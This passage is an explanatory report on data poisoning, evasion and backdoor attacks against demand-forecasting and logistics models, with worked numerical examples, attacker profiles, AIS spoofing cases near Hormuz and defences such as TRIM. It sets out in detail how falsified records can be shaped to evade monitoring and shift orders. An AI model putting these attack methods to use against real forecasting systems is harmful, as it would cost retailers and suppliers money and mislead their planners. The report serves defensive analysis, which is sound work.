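# Defending supply-chain forecasting and logistics models against data poisoning and evasion

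## How supply-chain models use data, and what poisoning and evasion are

Supply-chain forecasting uses past records to predict how much of each product customers will want and how long goods will take to arrive. Retailers, manufacturers and carriers do much of this forecasting with machine-learning models. In retail, the forecasts inform decisions on replenishment, allocation, pricing and stock control, according to *A Predict-then-Correct Loop Based on Few-Shot Continuous Contextual Bandit for Demand Forecasting* (2026). Someone who can change the records can therefore change what a company buys and where it sends goods. Data poisoning means falsifying the data used to train a model. Evasion means falsifying the data that a trained model uses to make a prediction.

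"Supply chain" here means the movement of goods. Security specialists also use the phrase for the software, hardware and ready-made models that engineers assemble into an AI system, as Smith and Ingram (2025) do in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*.

### From the till to the order

When a supermarket sells a carton of oat milk, the till records the sale, and a loyalty card may link it to a customer. *Flowr* (2026) describes an automated ordering system for large supermarket chains that uses these records. Its data flow is typical, although its forecaster, a fine-tuned language model, is still unusual. The system combines the till and loyalty records with holidays, promotions and seasonal patterns to produce a forecast for each product in each outlet. The forecast then goes to the programs that monitor stock and place orders.

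Demand is only one input to the order. The fashion retailer Zalando also uses shipment times, returns, costs, current stock and stock in transit to recommend orders (*Building a dynamic inventory optimisation system*, 2025). Suppose the shop sells 100 cartons a day, has 150 on hand and 200 on a lorry, and expects the next order to arrive in six days. It needs 600 cartons for those days, so it orders 250. If the supplier's system falsely reports nine days, the calculated need rises to 900 and the order to 550, even though the demand forecast is still correct.

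Deliveries may differ from what the ordering program requested. In *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, a study mostly by Amazon researchers, Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023) describe orders that a later program rounds up to a minimum or to full cases, suppliers that send 75 units against an order for 100, and single orders that arrive in several shipments. Rounding matters to an attacker because shifting a forecast by three cartons may leave the order unchanged or add a whole case to it. The company also uses its records of what arrived to estimate how the supplier will deliver next time.

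Outsiders write to this chain at several points, often as a normal part of doing business:

| Record | Who normally writes it | How an outsider could falsify or steer it | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Till and web-shop sales | Customers and shop staff | Fake web orders; bulk purchases followed by returns | Demand forecast |
| Promotion plan | Retailer and supplier together | A supplier announces support for a promotion and withdraws it | Expected sales jump |
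| Order confirmations and delivery dates | Supplier | Overstated delays, understated capacity | Size and timing of orders |
| Tracking and arrival scans | Carrier | False positions or times | Stock in transit, travel-time forecast |
| Weather, traffic and market feeds | Data vendor | An altered feed | Many forecasts at once |

The table lists openings for an attack but does not show how much a realistic attacker could do with them. There are too many records for people to guard these openings by reading them. One of the data sets in *SPADE-S* (2025), a paper on a large forecasting model, covers a single online retailer and holds more than 100 million weekly series.

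Some companies skip the separate forecast. *Pivoting Retail Supply Chain with Deep Generative Techniques* (2024), a survey, describes a model that goes straight from the input data to a suggested order, so planners have no forecast to check.

### What the forecaster reads

A forecaster predicts future values of a series from a stretch of recent values, called its window. A daily model for the oat milk might use the last 56 days to predict the next 28. To train it, engineers move the window through the sales history one day at a time. Each position gives one training example, made up of 56 days of input and the 28 days of sales that followed.

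Most retail models handle many series together. Each series, or channel, covers one product, one store or one road sensor. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) showed that small changes to the past values of a few series can shift the forecast for another series that has not been altered. An attacker may therefore not need access to oat milk's own records to distort orders for it.

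Training can also spread the influence of one product's data to other products. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) describes the now common practice of fitting one "global" model to every series at once, so that all products share the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A false history for one product can therefore, in principle, shift forecasts for another. The size of this effect in a catalogue of millions of products has to be measured, and sharing parameters might just as well dilute the damage.

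Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, compared gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, with neural networks and with pretrained models such as TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and Timestral. The pretrained models can forecast without training on the retailer's data. When they are used this way, poisoning the retailer's sales history can't corrupt their parameters, but false readings in the input window still reach them, and the retailer has to trust whoever assembled the original training data.

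Other models need retraining as new sales come in. For daily data the usual rhythm is once a week, Zanotti reports.

The common measure for all of them is mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between each forecast and its outcome.

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |outcome − forecast|

If the model predicts 100 cartons on each of four days and the shop sells 90, 110, 100 and 120, the gaps are 10, 10, 0 and 20, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is 10. Researchers who study attacks report the error on unaltered data (clean error) and on altered data (attacked error). Some instead measure how far the attack moves the forecast. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026), which follows false inputs through an electricity-price forecaster into a factory's production schedule, compares attacked forecasts with unattacked ones rather than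 with the real price. A shift in the forecast does not always increase the error, because an attack can move an inaccurate forecast closer to the true value.

MAE has weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. Zanotti points out that measures based on absolute error favour the median outcome, so for a slow product that sells on fewer than half of all days, a constant forecast of zero scores best. An average over many channels also hides concentrated damage. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026), a simulated attacker lowered the speed readings along a short stretch of freeway from 68.7 to 58.6 miles per hour. An undefended forecaster predicted a jam, with traffic moving at 31 mph. A forecaster trained on this attack still predicted 53.9 mph, which makes a five-mile trip look 26% longer, enough to send drivers another way, while the error across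 the whole network barely changed. These results apply more directly to lorry routing than to sales, but a retailer who watches one average over all products has the same problem.

### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

The standard definitions, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), distinguish poisoning from evasion by the stage at which the attacker acts. Here, f is the forecaster, θ its parameters, x the window and D the training data.

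- Poisoning changes D to some D′ before or during training. Training then produces different parameters θ′, and even a perfectly honest window gets the forecast f(x; θ′).
- Evasion leaves θ alone and changes the window. The forecast becomes f(x + δ; θ), where δ, the perturbation, is the difference between the altered readings and the true ones. Studies usually cap its size with a norm budget, such as at most 10 units per reading.
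- A backdoor is a form of poisoning with a delayed effect. The model forecasts normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its window, and then gives the output that the attacker wanted. NIST counts backdoors as the only attacks that need control over both the training data and the live input.

NIST also distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model's predictions overall from poisoning aimed at a few predictions. Ordinary accuracy monitoring usually detects the first kind. A supplier who wanted a retailer to under-order one rival product would use the second.

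These definitions grew up around classifiers, models that put things into categories, where an attack has plainly worked once spam gets the label "not spam". A forecast has no label to flip. Nearly any change to the window moves the number a little, so somebody has to say how much movement counts. Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, proposes to look at the decision: the attack succeeds if it makes the company do something against its own interest. In his supermarket example, an attacker falsifies three weeks of sales for one product, and the best stock for the coming weekend falls from 136 units to 116. (Naveiro gives the attacker's aim as a cut of at least 20%; the cut he reports is 20 units, or about 15%.)

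### Two cases that strain the definitions

Suppose Monday's record falsely shows 400 cartons instead of 100. That night, the false figure is in the input window of a model trained the week before, and the model's forecast is too high. This is evasion. When the company retrains the model on Sunday, the unchanged record is part of the training data, so the attack becomes poisoning.

With a 56-day window, the false figure drops out of the live input after 56 days, but it stays in the training data for as long as the company trains on that stretch of history. There it eventually appears in 84 examples, 56 times as an input and 28 times as part of the answer the model must learn to give. Zanotti's experiments kept all past data at every retraining, which he says most practitioners do, especially with short series. Under that practice, the false figure stays in the training data unless someone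 corrects it. A company that catches a false live reading and overrides the forecast therefore also has to correct the stored record before the next training run.

NIST gives an industrial example of the same blurring between evasion and poisoning. Operators often retrain the detectors that guard control systems on data collected during normal operation, so an attacker can feed them corrupted sensor signals until they accept real attacks as normal. The distinction disappears altogether in Naveiro's supermarket example, because the model updates itself after each observation.

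Retraining models less often would leave more time for checks, but it would also keep a poisoned model in service longer. Accuracy seems to suffer little. On two large sets of retail sales, Zanotti found that less frequent retraining hardly changed the accuracy of single-number forecasts for most of his ten models, and that even a year without retraining reduced it by less than 5%. He attributes these small losses to stable demand. Forecasts of the range of possible sales did get worse on one of the two sets.

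The other difficult case is one of naming. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, studied a forecaster that computes each value as a weighted sum of the values just before it. In their running example the weights are 0.5 for the previous day and −0.6 for the day before that. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecast for Wednesday is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. The forecaster feeds this result back in and gets −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday. (The values can go below zero if they measure departures from an average.)

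The attacker misreports Monday and Tuesday to pull the three forecasts towards a target. If she reports Tuesday as 3, the forecasts become 0.9, −1.35 and about −1.22, so the first rises and the next two fall. Because every forecast is linear in the reported values, she can use standard software to calculate exactly which false values minimise the squared distance between the forecasts and her target, within a limit on how much she may alter. She cannot reach some targets, such as 1, 10 and 10, because the model's next forecast after 1 and 10 is always 4.4. She can work out the weights herself from the three original forecasts if she knows that the model uses two past days and that Tuesday's true value was 2.

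Alfeld and colleagues also tried the attack on US natural-gas prices from 2014, with an attacker who could only increase past values, and only by a small total amount. The attacker came close to the best achievable forecast when the goal was two upward spikes. When the goal was two dips, the attack produced the second but fell short on the first.

The attack that Alfeld and colleagues call poisoning is evasion by NIST's definitions, because it changes the inputs to what their abstract calls "a fixed, known model" and leaves the weights unchanged. They themselves compare the attacker's motive to that of a spammer evading a trained filter. Their label is understandable, because the attacker rewrites past values, which look like training data. The distinction matters because a company that screened records only before training would not stop this attack. The attack would become poisoning if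 the forecaster re-estimated the weights from the falsified figures.

### Misleading records without an attacker

Many misleading records have innocent causes. Staff miscount, scanners fail, and a shop with an empty shelf records no sales, however many people wanted the product. Andaz and colleagues note that low stock can censor recorded demand in this way, and that a supplier's own shortage can censor arrivals. A forecasting model trained on these zeros will predict too little demand, just as it would if an attacker had entered them. Unlike accidental errors, however, an attacker's errors are placed where they change the order most, and the attacker can try again after a correction.

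A real demand shock, by contrast, produces records that look wrong but are true. Iyer and Dabbeeru write that promotions move retail sales more than anything else in the plan, and that sales can dip before and after a promotion because shoppers stock up and then buy less. A company that deleted every sudden jump would lose the data its model most needs to learn from. Attackers can exploit this by making false data look like a real change in demand. Naveiro assumed a supermarket that continually checks whether its model predicts new sales as well as an alternative model does. An attack that only minimised the size of the falsification would have raised an alarm. He then designed an attack to evade the check by making the false weekend sales decline gradually, as they would for a product going out of fashion, and it raised no alarm. Both attacks reduced the order to 116 units.

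Strategic over-ordering is harder to classify. A shop that expects its wholesaler to ration a scarce product may order 200 units in the hope of getting the 100 it needs. The order is genuine but overstates demand. Alfeld and colleagues describe a related case, in which a paper mill switches on heaters to push up a forecast of electricity use. The meter readings are correct, so "falsified data" does not quite describe it. The sensible way to distinguish bargaining from an attack is by purpose. A shop that pads an order to secure supply is bargaining, and deposits or cancellation fees will curb this more effectively than any algorithm. A customer who places orders to move the wholesaler's forecast, and means to cancel them afterwards, is attacking the model. The wholesaler may not be able to tell the two apart from the order book alone.

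### What a wrong forecast costs

Zalando (2026) describes stock control as a balance between holding too much stock, which ties up capital in storage and clearance, and holding too little, which leaves items out of stock when customers want them. The costs of the two are seldom equal, and a one-period example shows what that means for forecast errors.

A shop orders once. Demand D follows a normal distribution with mean 1,000 and standard deviation 100. Each unsold unit costs 2 and each missing unit costs 8. For an order of Q units the expected cost is

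C(Q) = 2 × E[max(Q − D, 0)] + 8 × E[max(D − Q, 0)]

One more unit costs 2 if it stays on the shelf and saves 8 if someone buys it. The shop should therefore keep adding units until the chance that demand falls within the order reaches 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8. For a normal distribution that point lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, at about 1,084 units. With z = (Q − 1,000)/100, and with φ and Φ as the standard normal density and cumulative probability, the cost works out as

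C(Q) = 2(Q − 1,000) + 1,000 × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))]

Now suppose an attacker shifts the forecast mean up or down by 10%, while true demand and the shop's assumed standard deviation of 100 stay the same.

| Forecast mean | Order | Expected unsold units | Expected missing units | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (correct) | 1,084 | 95.3 | 11.2 | 280 |
| 1,100 (10% too high) | 1,184 | 185.4 | 1.3 | 381 |
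| 900 (10% too low) | 984 | 32.5 | 48.3 | 451 |

Both false forecasts miss the true mean by 100 units, but the high one adds about 101 to the cost and the low one about 171. If the two unit costs were swapped, as they might be for fresh fish, the high forecast would do more damage. An attacker who knows the product's margins can therefore work out whether a high or a low forecast would do more harm.

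A forecast that is 1% off in either direction adds about 1.4 to the cost, so a defence can allow small shifts in the forecast. An attacker can also distort the estimated variability of demand. If false records left the mean forecast at 1,000 but made demand look half as variable as it is, the shop would order 1,042 units and the expected cost would rise to about 308.

The quantile loss in Zanotti's study accounts for this asymmetry by weighting each unit of under-forecast by q and each unit of over-forecast by 1 − q. At q = 0.8, the loss equals the shop's cost divided by ten. When a study of attacks reports only MAE, readers can't tell how much the forecast errors would cost.

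### Three families of defence

Adversarial training alters the model's training inputs, within a set limit, to make its error as large as possible, and trains the model to forecast correctly from the altered inputs. Robust model designs restrict how far a few false values can move a forecast, for instance by combining forecasts from many randomly altered copies of the same input window. Some of these designs come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit can push the prediction past a stated bound. Anomaly detection compares stored or incoming data with the values expected from past data, related series or a model, and flags whatever does not fit.

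NIST cautions that many defences against attacks on machine learning are supported by experiments but not by proof, and that adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on clean data.

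## What a realistic attacker can know, reach and want

The easiest way to attack a forecaster in an experiment is to let the attacker see the model's parameters and every reading in the window, and change all the readings slightly. A supplier or a rival shop has nothing like that access. Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, came closer to real conditions by letting the attacker alter only 10% of the sensors in a road network. The attack still raised the mean absolute error across the network from 1.975 to 6.13. But on the larger of their two Californian networks, 10% is 32 sensors, and the attacker chooses them again as traffic changes. Few people could break into that many roadside devices.

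*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, the source of the false freeway jam described earlier, rejects such settings as unrealistic. It limits the attacker's knowledge of the model, the data the attacker can alter, the data the attacker can see, the attacker's goal, and the values a false reading can take. All five limits have counterparts in a supply chain.

### Five limits on the attacker

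The study calls the sensors that the attacker can observe S_o, those the attacker can alter S_a, and those whose forecasts the attacker wants to move S_t. The attack is then a search for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise Σ (over i in S_t) loss(f(x + δ; θ)_i, y_i), with δ_i = 0 for every sensor outside S_a

where y_i is the true outcome at sensor i. The targets need not be among the altered sensors, since a false value in one channel can shift the forecast for another.

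Companies keep their forecasters secret, so the attacker does not know f or θ. The attacker can still train a surrogate on public data, find false readings that fool it, and hope that they fool the real model too. The study tried this with five traffic forecasters on three data sets, using each forecaster as a surrogate for all the others. Whichever surrogate was used, the false readings raised the error on the targeted stretch of road, though by less than an attacker with the real model could. Most of the study's other results assume full knowledge of the model, as an upper bound. Public sales data are scarcer than public traffic data, but a rival seller could train a surrogate on its own sales of similar goods. We cannot tell from the traffic results how well that surrogate would imitate a large retailer's forecaster.

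Corrupting a road sensor takes physical or network access, so the study's attacker targets just five connected sensors. Choosing them takes little expertise. One method ranks sensors by how strongly a surrogate model reacts to them, while a simpler one counts each sensor's connections on the public road map. The map method did more damage than the surrogate method in three of four tests, and in the fourth, altering randomly chosen sensors did more damage than either. Keeping the model secret therefore protects a company less than controlling who can write to its data. In retail, the equivalent of a well-connected sensor might be a best-seller whose sales help predict those of other products, and any shopper could name a few best-sellers.

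The attacker also sees only part of the network and has to estimate the rest, for instance by assuming that neighbouring sensors report similar speeds. Attacks grew stronger as the attacker observed more sensors. The estimates work because traffic is similar at neighbouring sensors. Sales of oat milk and light bulbs have much less in common, so a supplier who sees only its own products would probably estimate the rest of the catalogue less accurately.

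The study's attacker has a local goal, such as inflating the predicted travel time on a rival route or sending traffic past a chosen place, since nobody gains much from making a whole city's forecasts slightly worse. A supply-chain attacker would likewise care about one product, in certain stores, in the week before a big order.

A false reading has to look plausible, because even a basic check rejects a lone impossible value. It must lie within the range the sensor can report and be consistent with readings taken nearby and at around the same time.

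The table applies the five limits to four kinds of attacker. These profiles are illustrations, with no particular incident behind them.

| Attacker | Knows about the forecaster | Can alter | Can see | Might want | What keeps a false value believable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | How orders respond to its messages | Its own delivery dates, capacity and promotion plans | Orders for its goods, sometimes their sales | Larger or earlier orders; fewer orders for a rival brand | Dates must fit its record of past deliveries |
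| Rival seller | Very little | Web orders and returns | Public prices and stock status | Empty shelves or surplus stock at a competitor | Orders need real payments and addresses |
| Hacker in a carrier's feed | Very little | Positions and arrival times of everything the carrier moves | The same shipments | A ransom; a load sent to the wrong place | Speeds must be possible and scans must match real arrivals |
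| Insider | Possibly everything, including the alarms | Stored sales and stock figures | Most company records | A bonus, a bribe from a supplier, revenge | Figures must survive stock counts and audits |

Of the four attackers, only the insider comes close to the all-knowing attacker assumed in most experiments. Naveiro gives a second example besides the supermarket. An advertising company will pay 100 for a place on a web page if it expects enough visitors to cover the price. Each visitor is worth 0.95, so the forecast must be above about 105. Without tampering, it is around 80. An insider adds fake visits to the 20 most recent readings, in a pattern that does not trigger the company's monitoring. This raises the forecast for a point 50 steps ahead above 105, so the company buys an advertisement that will lose money.

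The insider in this example can only add visits, not remove them. A rival seller who places fake orders has the same limitation, and can more easily make a competitor overstock a product than run out of it. How far an attacker must shift the forecast depends on how close it already is to the level that would change the decision. The insider had to raise the forecast by nearly a third, but if the unaltered forecast had been 104, a couple of extra expected visitors would have been enough.

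### Why a norm budget fits business records badly

A norm budget usually limits the change δ_i to every reading i, so that |δ_i| ≤ ε. The rule comes from image research, where it makes sense because people do not notice a change of a few shades in each pixel, and whoever sends an image file can change all its pixels as easily as one.

The same rule is both too generous and too strict for business records. Suppose the budget is 10 units per reading. To use it in full, an attacker would have to change every product's sales figure for every day in the window, which is 560,000 records for 10,000 products over 56 days. Yet a supplier who overstates the expected sales of a promotion by 5,000 cartons would exceed the budget, even though this takes only one false number in a plan that the supplier helps to write. Some researchers instead let each reading change by a percentage, such as 10%. The permitted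 change is then 0.3 of a carton on a day when three cartons sell, and zero on a day when none do, although a few fake web orders would be easy to place.

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* replaces the norm budget with a price on implausibility. The attacker picks a false traffic jam as the desired forecast and looks for the readings that minimise

distance from the forecast jam + 0.02 × total size of the changes + 1.0 × disagreement with neighbouring sensors + 0.3 × jerkiness

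Jerkiness is the sum of |x_t − 2x_(t−1) + x_(t−2)| over time. Speeds of 60, 55 and 50 mph score zero because the slowdown is steady, while 60, 60 and 40 mph score 20. Size has a small weight, so large falsifications add little to the penalty as long as they resemble a real slowdown.

On speed data from the San Francisco Bay Area, a norm-bounded attack raised one forecaster's error on the targeted stretch from 1.9 to 6.1 mph. An attack shaped like congestion, with no norm budget, raised it to 41.1 mph. The second attack could also alter the sensors next to the five targeted ones, so dropping the budget does not explain the whole difference. Still, a company that tested this forecaster only within the norm budget would have badly underestimated how much error an attacker could cause.

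Sales records have to agree with each other in ways that road sensors do not. Opening stock plus deliveries minus sales should equal closing stock. If a hacker adds 400 false sales of oat milk to the database, the next stock count will find 400 cartons that should have gone. A rival who really buys 400 cartons and returns them a week later passes this check, because every record is true. That makes money the natural limit on such an attack:

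Σ c_i × |δ_i| ≤ B

Here c_i is the cost of changing record i by one unit, B is the attacker's budget, and c_i is infinite for any record the attacker can't reach. If each fake order costs 3 euros in postage and fees, 400 of them cost 1,200 euros. A retailer can estimate these costs and raise them, for instance by charging for returns, but it has no comparable way to choose a realistic ε.

### One reading appears in many windows

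A forecasting model with a 56-day window uses Monday's sales in 56 successive daily forecasts, whereas an image classifier processes a photograph once. Most attack methods compute the best false values for each window separately, so they may require Monday's sales to be 110 in one window and 90 in the next, even though the database holds only one figure for Monday.

An attacker can gain much less when it must use the same false value for every forecast. In the model that Alfeld and colleagues used, the forecast is 0.5 times the previous day's value minus 0.6 times the value of the day before that. Suppose an attacker can change Monday's value by up to 1 and wants to raise the next-day forecasts for both Tuesday and Wednesday. Each unit added to Monday's value raises Tuesday's forecast by 0.5 and lowers Wednesday's by 0.6. If the attacker could give the model a different Monday value for each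 forecast, it would add 1 for the first and subtract 1 for the second, raising the forecasts by 1.1 in total. With one value for both, the best choice is to subtract 1, which lowers Tuesday's forecast by 0.5 and raises Wednesday's by 0.6, for a total gain of 0.1.

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, built this restriction into the attack. Their method stores one perturbation per reading, at most 10% of the reading's value, and improves it in ten rounds. In each round it

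1. applies the current perturbations to the whole series and cuts the result into windows;
2. calculates, for each window separately, how the forecast error would respond to a small change in each reading;
3. adds up these responses for each reading over all the windows that contain it;
4. moves the reading by 1% of its value in the direction that the sum indicates, with some weight on the directions of earlier rounds.

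In the example above, the responses to Monday's value are 0.5 and −0.6. They add up to −0.1, so the method would lower Monday.

Su and colleagues tested four forecasters on electricity-transformer readings, electricity consumption and road occupancy, using 96 readings to predict the next 96. When the attacker knew the model, the mean squared error, averaged over the forecasters, rose by 10.9% on the transformer readings, 25.7% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on road occupancy. When the attacker had only a surrogate model, the increases were 6.5%, 8.0% and 2.1%.

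An attack is much weaker when it must be consistent, giving each reading the same value in every window. Against one forecaster on the road data, seven of eight older methods raised the error by between 60% and 105% without this constraint, while the consistent attack raised it by 15.5%. When Su and colleagues made the older methods consistent by picking one of the conflicting values for each reading at random, none raised the error by more than 4%. These results cover one forecaster on one data set, but they suggest that studies that treat windows as separate inputs can exaggerate the danger several times over.

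The effect of the inconsistent attacks also depended on which model received the false readings. When the researchers gave the same readings to three other forecasting models, the average error changed by 1% or less, and with most of the methods it fell.

Even the consistent attack needs more access and information than a real attacker would have. It alters every reading in every channel, which exceeds the limit on reach. It also needs future readings, because it chooses each false value using every window that contains the original reading. The last of these windows, together with the outcomes to be predicted from it, extends 191 readings past that point. Someone tampering with a live feed would have to guess those values. Liu and colleagues had handled a similar problem in their traffic attack by replacing the unknown future values with the model's own forecast plus a little random noise.

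None of the three data sets contains sales, so the percentages should not be applied to a shop. The restriction still applies there, with two exceptions. First, some business records change legitimately. A carrier may revise an expected arrival time every few hours, and a false revision would be hard to tell from the true ones. Second, an insider who controls the program that fetches the forecaster's data can give each window a different value for the same Monday without changing the database. Comparing the forecaster's actual inputs with the stored records would expose this.

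### Attacking while the data arrive

An attacker on a live feed has to act before seeing later data, and usually has only a short history to work from. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, studied this case with minute-by-minute electricity readings from one household and from 25 homes in Austin, Texas. Their attacker stores a rolling window of recent data and attacks at fewer than 10% of time steps, but still has full knowledge of the model.

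The method times its attacks using the forecaster's prediction interval, the range that should contain the next reading with a chosen probability. It records recent interval widths and attacks when the current one is among the widest 10%. It then shifts the input in the direction that increases the error, by up to 5%, 10% or 15% of the range of the data.

The paper reports that errors under the selective attack were up to 2.17 times as large as under an attack without selective timing for the single household, and up to 2.42 times as large for the Austin homes. These ratios do not compare attacked forecasts with clean ones. Each error covers only the moments when that attack struck, and the two attacks struck at different moments. The selective attack struck when the forecast interval was wide, which normally means that the forecast is uncertain, although the paper describes a wide interval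 as a sign of confidence. Errors would probably have been larger at those moments even without an attack, and the paper gives no clean error for them.

The household results fit this suspicion. When the researchers tripled the size of the simplest attack, from 5% to 15%, the selective version's error rose only from 0.253 to 0.297, while the other version's doubled from 0.117 to 0.237. If the perturbation had caused most of the selective attack's error, tripling it should have raised that error more. So *INTARG* does not establish how much harm good timing adds. It also does not describe a rule for keeping an altered reading the same when it reappears in the next window.

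The timing of an attack may matter more in ordering than in electricity use. A supplier receives a retailer's orders, so it knows which day the retailer sends them. It can tell, without watching prediction intervals, that a false delay notice does the most damage the night before. The retailer could therefore double-check late changes to delivery dates on the day it orders.

### Falsified logistics data outside the laboratory

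The best-documented recent cases come from the sea around the Strait of Hormuz. Ships there broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and energy analysts use these signals, collected by tracking companies, to follow oil shipments. Since the end of February 2026, interference with satellite navigation has corrupted many of the positions. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* reported signs that ships were receiving substitute signals with wrong coordinates. Pole Star Global's *The Strait of Hormuz Has Become a Digital Minefield*, a press release from a company that sells vessel tracking, reported suspicious positions for 231 of 3,396 ships. The disruption continued into November, when *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reported jamming aimed at up to 1,000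 ships a day.

Much of this false data would fail a simple plausibility check. Rigzone's *Ship Signals Erratic as Hormuz Tensions Escalate* describes about 120 vessels that appeared to be inland near Abu Dhabi, travelling at almost 50 knots without changing position. Pole Star Global found a tanker apparently travelling at 102 knots.

Other signals were harder to dismiss. In March, ships seemed to be sailing in straight lines towards the strait, according to Schuler's *Electronic Fog of War* (2026). The tracking platform MarineTraffic identified these tracks as false by comparing them with the ships' reported headings and simultaneous movements. In November, a large Iranian tanker called "Khat Shekan" appeared to pass the US naval blockade. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) called this an unlikely course for a ship with no track record. The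 specialist service TankerTrackers said within hours that no such ship existed, and satellite images showed no vessel making the voyage, according to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026).

These cases show that an attacker can sometimes reach more than a few sensors. Interference with satellite navigation can shift the reported positions of hundreds of ships at once, and a check that compares each ship with its neighbours is much less useful when the neighbours' positions are wrong too. A company should therefore work out how many records depend on one signal, login or vendor, and treat that whole group as the data an attacker could alter.

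The motives behind the interference had little to do with forecasting. The Insider, citing analysts at the tracking service Starboard Maritime Intelligence, linked the interference to coastal states' electronic warfare, which might make satellite-guided strikes harder. An analyst quoted by Rigzone said that shipping data "got caught in the crossfire". Some crews entered "China Owner and All Crew" as their destination, apparently to avoid being shot at. A model that predicts arrivals from positions and destinations would still receive the false entries. Schuler reports that the analytics firm Kpler responded with extra monitoring to filter out bad data.

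The closest case on the roads is a 2020 art project in which Simon Weckert used 99 smartphones to create a false traffic jam on Google Maps. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* cites this project and a research demonstration as evidence that spoofed feeds have already made traffic signals cause congestion. That overstates the evidence, since the phones changed a map and the attack on traffic signals was an experiment.

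None of these incidents is a confirmed attack on a machine-learning model that a company used to forecast demand, set orders or plan deliveries. They involve ship positions and one road map, so they don't show how often fake orders or freight fraud mislead such models. A retailer hit by fake orders might notice only a poor forecast and attribute it to the weather.

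## Removing poisoned records before or during training

Targeted poisoning changes one chosen forecast but barely affects the model's overall accuracy, and it can take very few false records. Suppose a retailer trains a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, on 1,000 weekly sales records. Sales are about 100 cartons in an ordinary week, give or take 20. Two records come from a December promotion, when sales reached 160, and the model has a separate weight for that promotion. It learns a weight of 60 and forecasts sales of 160 for the next December promotion. An attacker then adds two false records in which the promotion sold only 100 cartons. The weight drops to 30, the average uplift over the four records, so the forecast drops to 130. No other forecast changes. If the retailer checks 500 forecasts, one of them for a promotion that again sells 160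 cartons, the mean absolute error rises by 30/500, or 0.06 cartons.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that targeted attacks leave no trace in the data as a whole, so defenders should identify and protect the predictions that are easiest to poison. The paper measures attacks by their success rate, which suits classifiers better than forecasts, but the advice makes sense for demand forecasting too. Forecasts based on very few records, such as those for a yearly promotion or a new product, are the obvious candidates for protection.

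### Dropping the records that fit worst

Most methods for cleaning training data expect false records to fit the model worse than true ones. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, built a defence called TRIM on this expectation. The defender has N records, supposes that p of them are false, and wants to keep the other n = N − p. TRIM then works as follows:

1. Pick n records at random and fit the model to them.
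2. Calculate the fitted model's error on all N records.
3. Keep the n records with the smallest errors and refit the model to those.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average error on the kept records stops falling.

A record dropped in one round can return in the next. The procedure is a shortcut for a problem too large to solve by trying every subset: find the parameters θ and the set I of n records that together minimise

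(1/n) × Σ (over i in I) (f(x_i; θ) − y_i)²

The simplest forecaster predicts the mean of past sales. If the eight true figures are 96, 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102 and 104, their mean is 100, and adding two false values of 200 raises it to 120. The false values then have errors of 80 and the true ones at most 24, so trimming the two records with the largest errors restores the mean to 100.

Two false values of 106 do less damage but are harder to remove. They raise the mean to 101.2. The true value 96 now has the largest error, at 5.2, followed by the two values of 106, at 4.8 each. Trimming removes the 96 and one 106, leaving a mean of 101.25, slightly worse than with no defence. Refitting does not help, because the same two records again have the largest errors.

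That calculation starts from the mean of all ten values. The published algorithm starts from a random subset, and in this example the choice of subset can change the result. Of the 45 possible subsets of eight, 15 lead to the correct mean of 100, 22 lead to 101.25, and two lead to 102.25 because the algorithm keeps both false values and drops the 96 and 98. For the other six, the result depends on how the algorithm breaks ties between equal errors. The defender could run TRIM from many random subsets and keep the result with the smallest squared error, which is the correct one here.

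An attacker who expects this defense can add two values of 104 instead, which gives an undefended mean of 100.8. Keeping the eight values with the smallest squared error removes the legitimate 96 and 98 and raises the mean to 101.75. The defense therefore more than doubles the damage, even if it searches perfectly for those eight values.

TRIM did very well in tests by its inventors, Jagielski and colleagues. They used 1,400 records from each of three data sets, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates and house prices, with between 4% and 20% of the training records false. On the house prices, the attack multiplied the mean squared error of one linear model by 60. With TRIM, the error stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's, or fell below it, on all three data sets. But TRIM was given the number of false records, and the attack was designed only to damage an undefended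 model.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If p false records join n genuine ones, with p smaller than n, the best solution to the trimming problem has a mean squared error of at most n/(n − p) times the ordinary training error on clean data. With one false record for every five genuine ones, that factor is 1.25. TRIM may stop short of the best solution. The bound also covers only n − p of the genuine records, and says nothing about the other p. In the December example p is 2, and the two records outside the guarantee can be the two genuine promotions. All four promotion records have an error of 30 under the poisoned model, so TRIM has no way to tell the true pair from the false pair. (Training separate models on separate parts of the data can give a different kind of guarantee, but that is a matter of model design.)

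### Limiting how hard a record can pull

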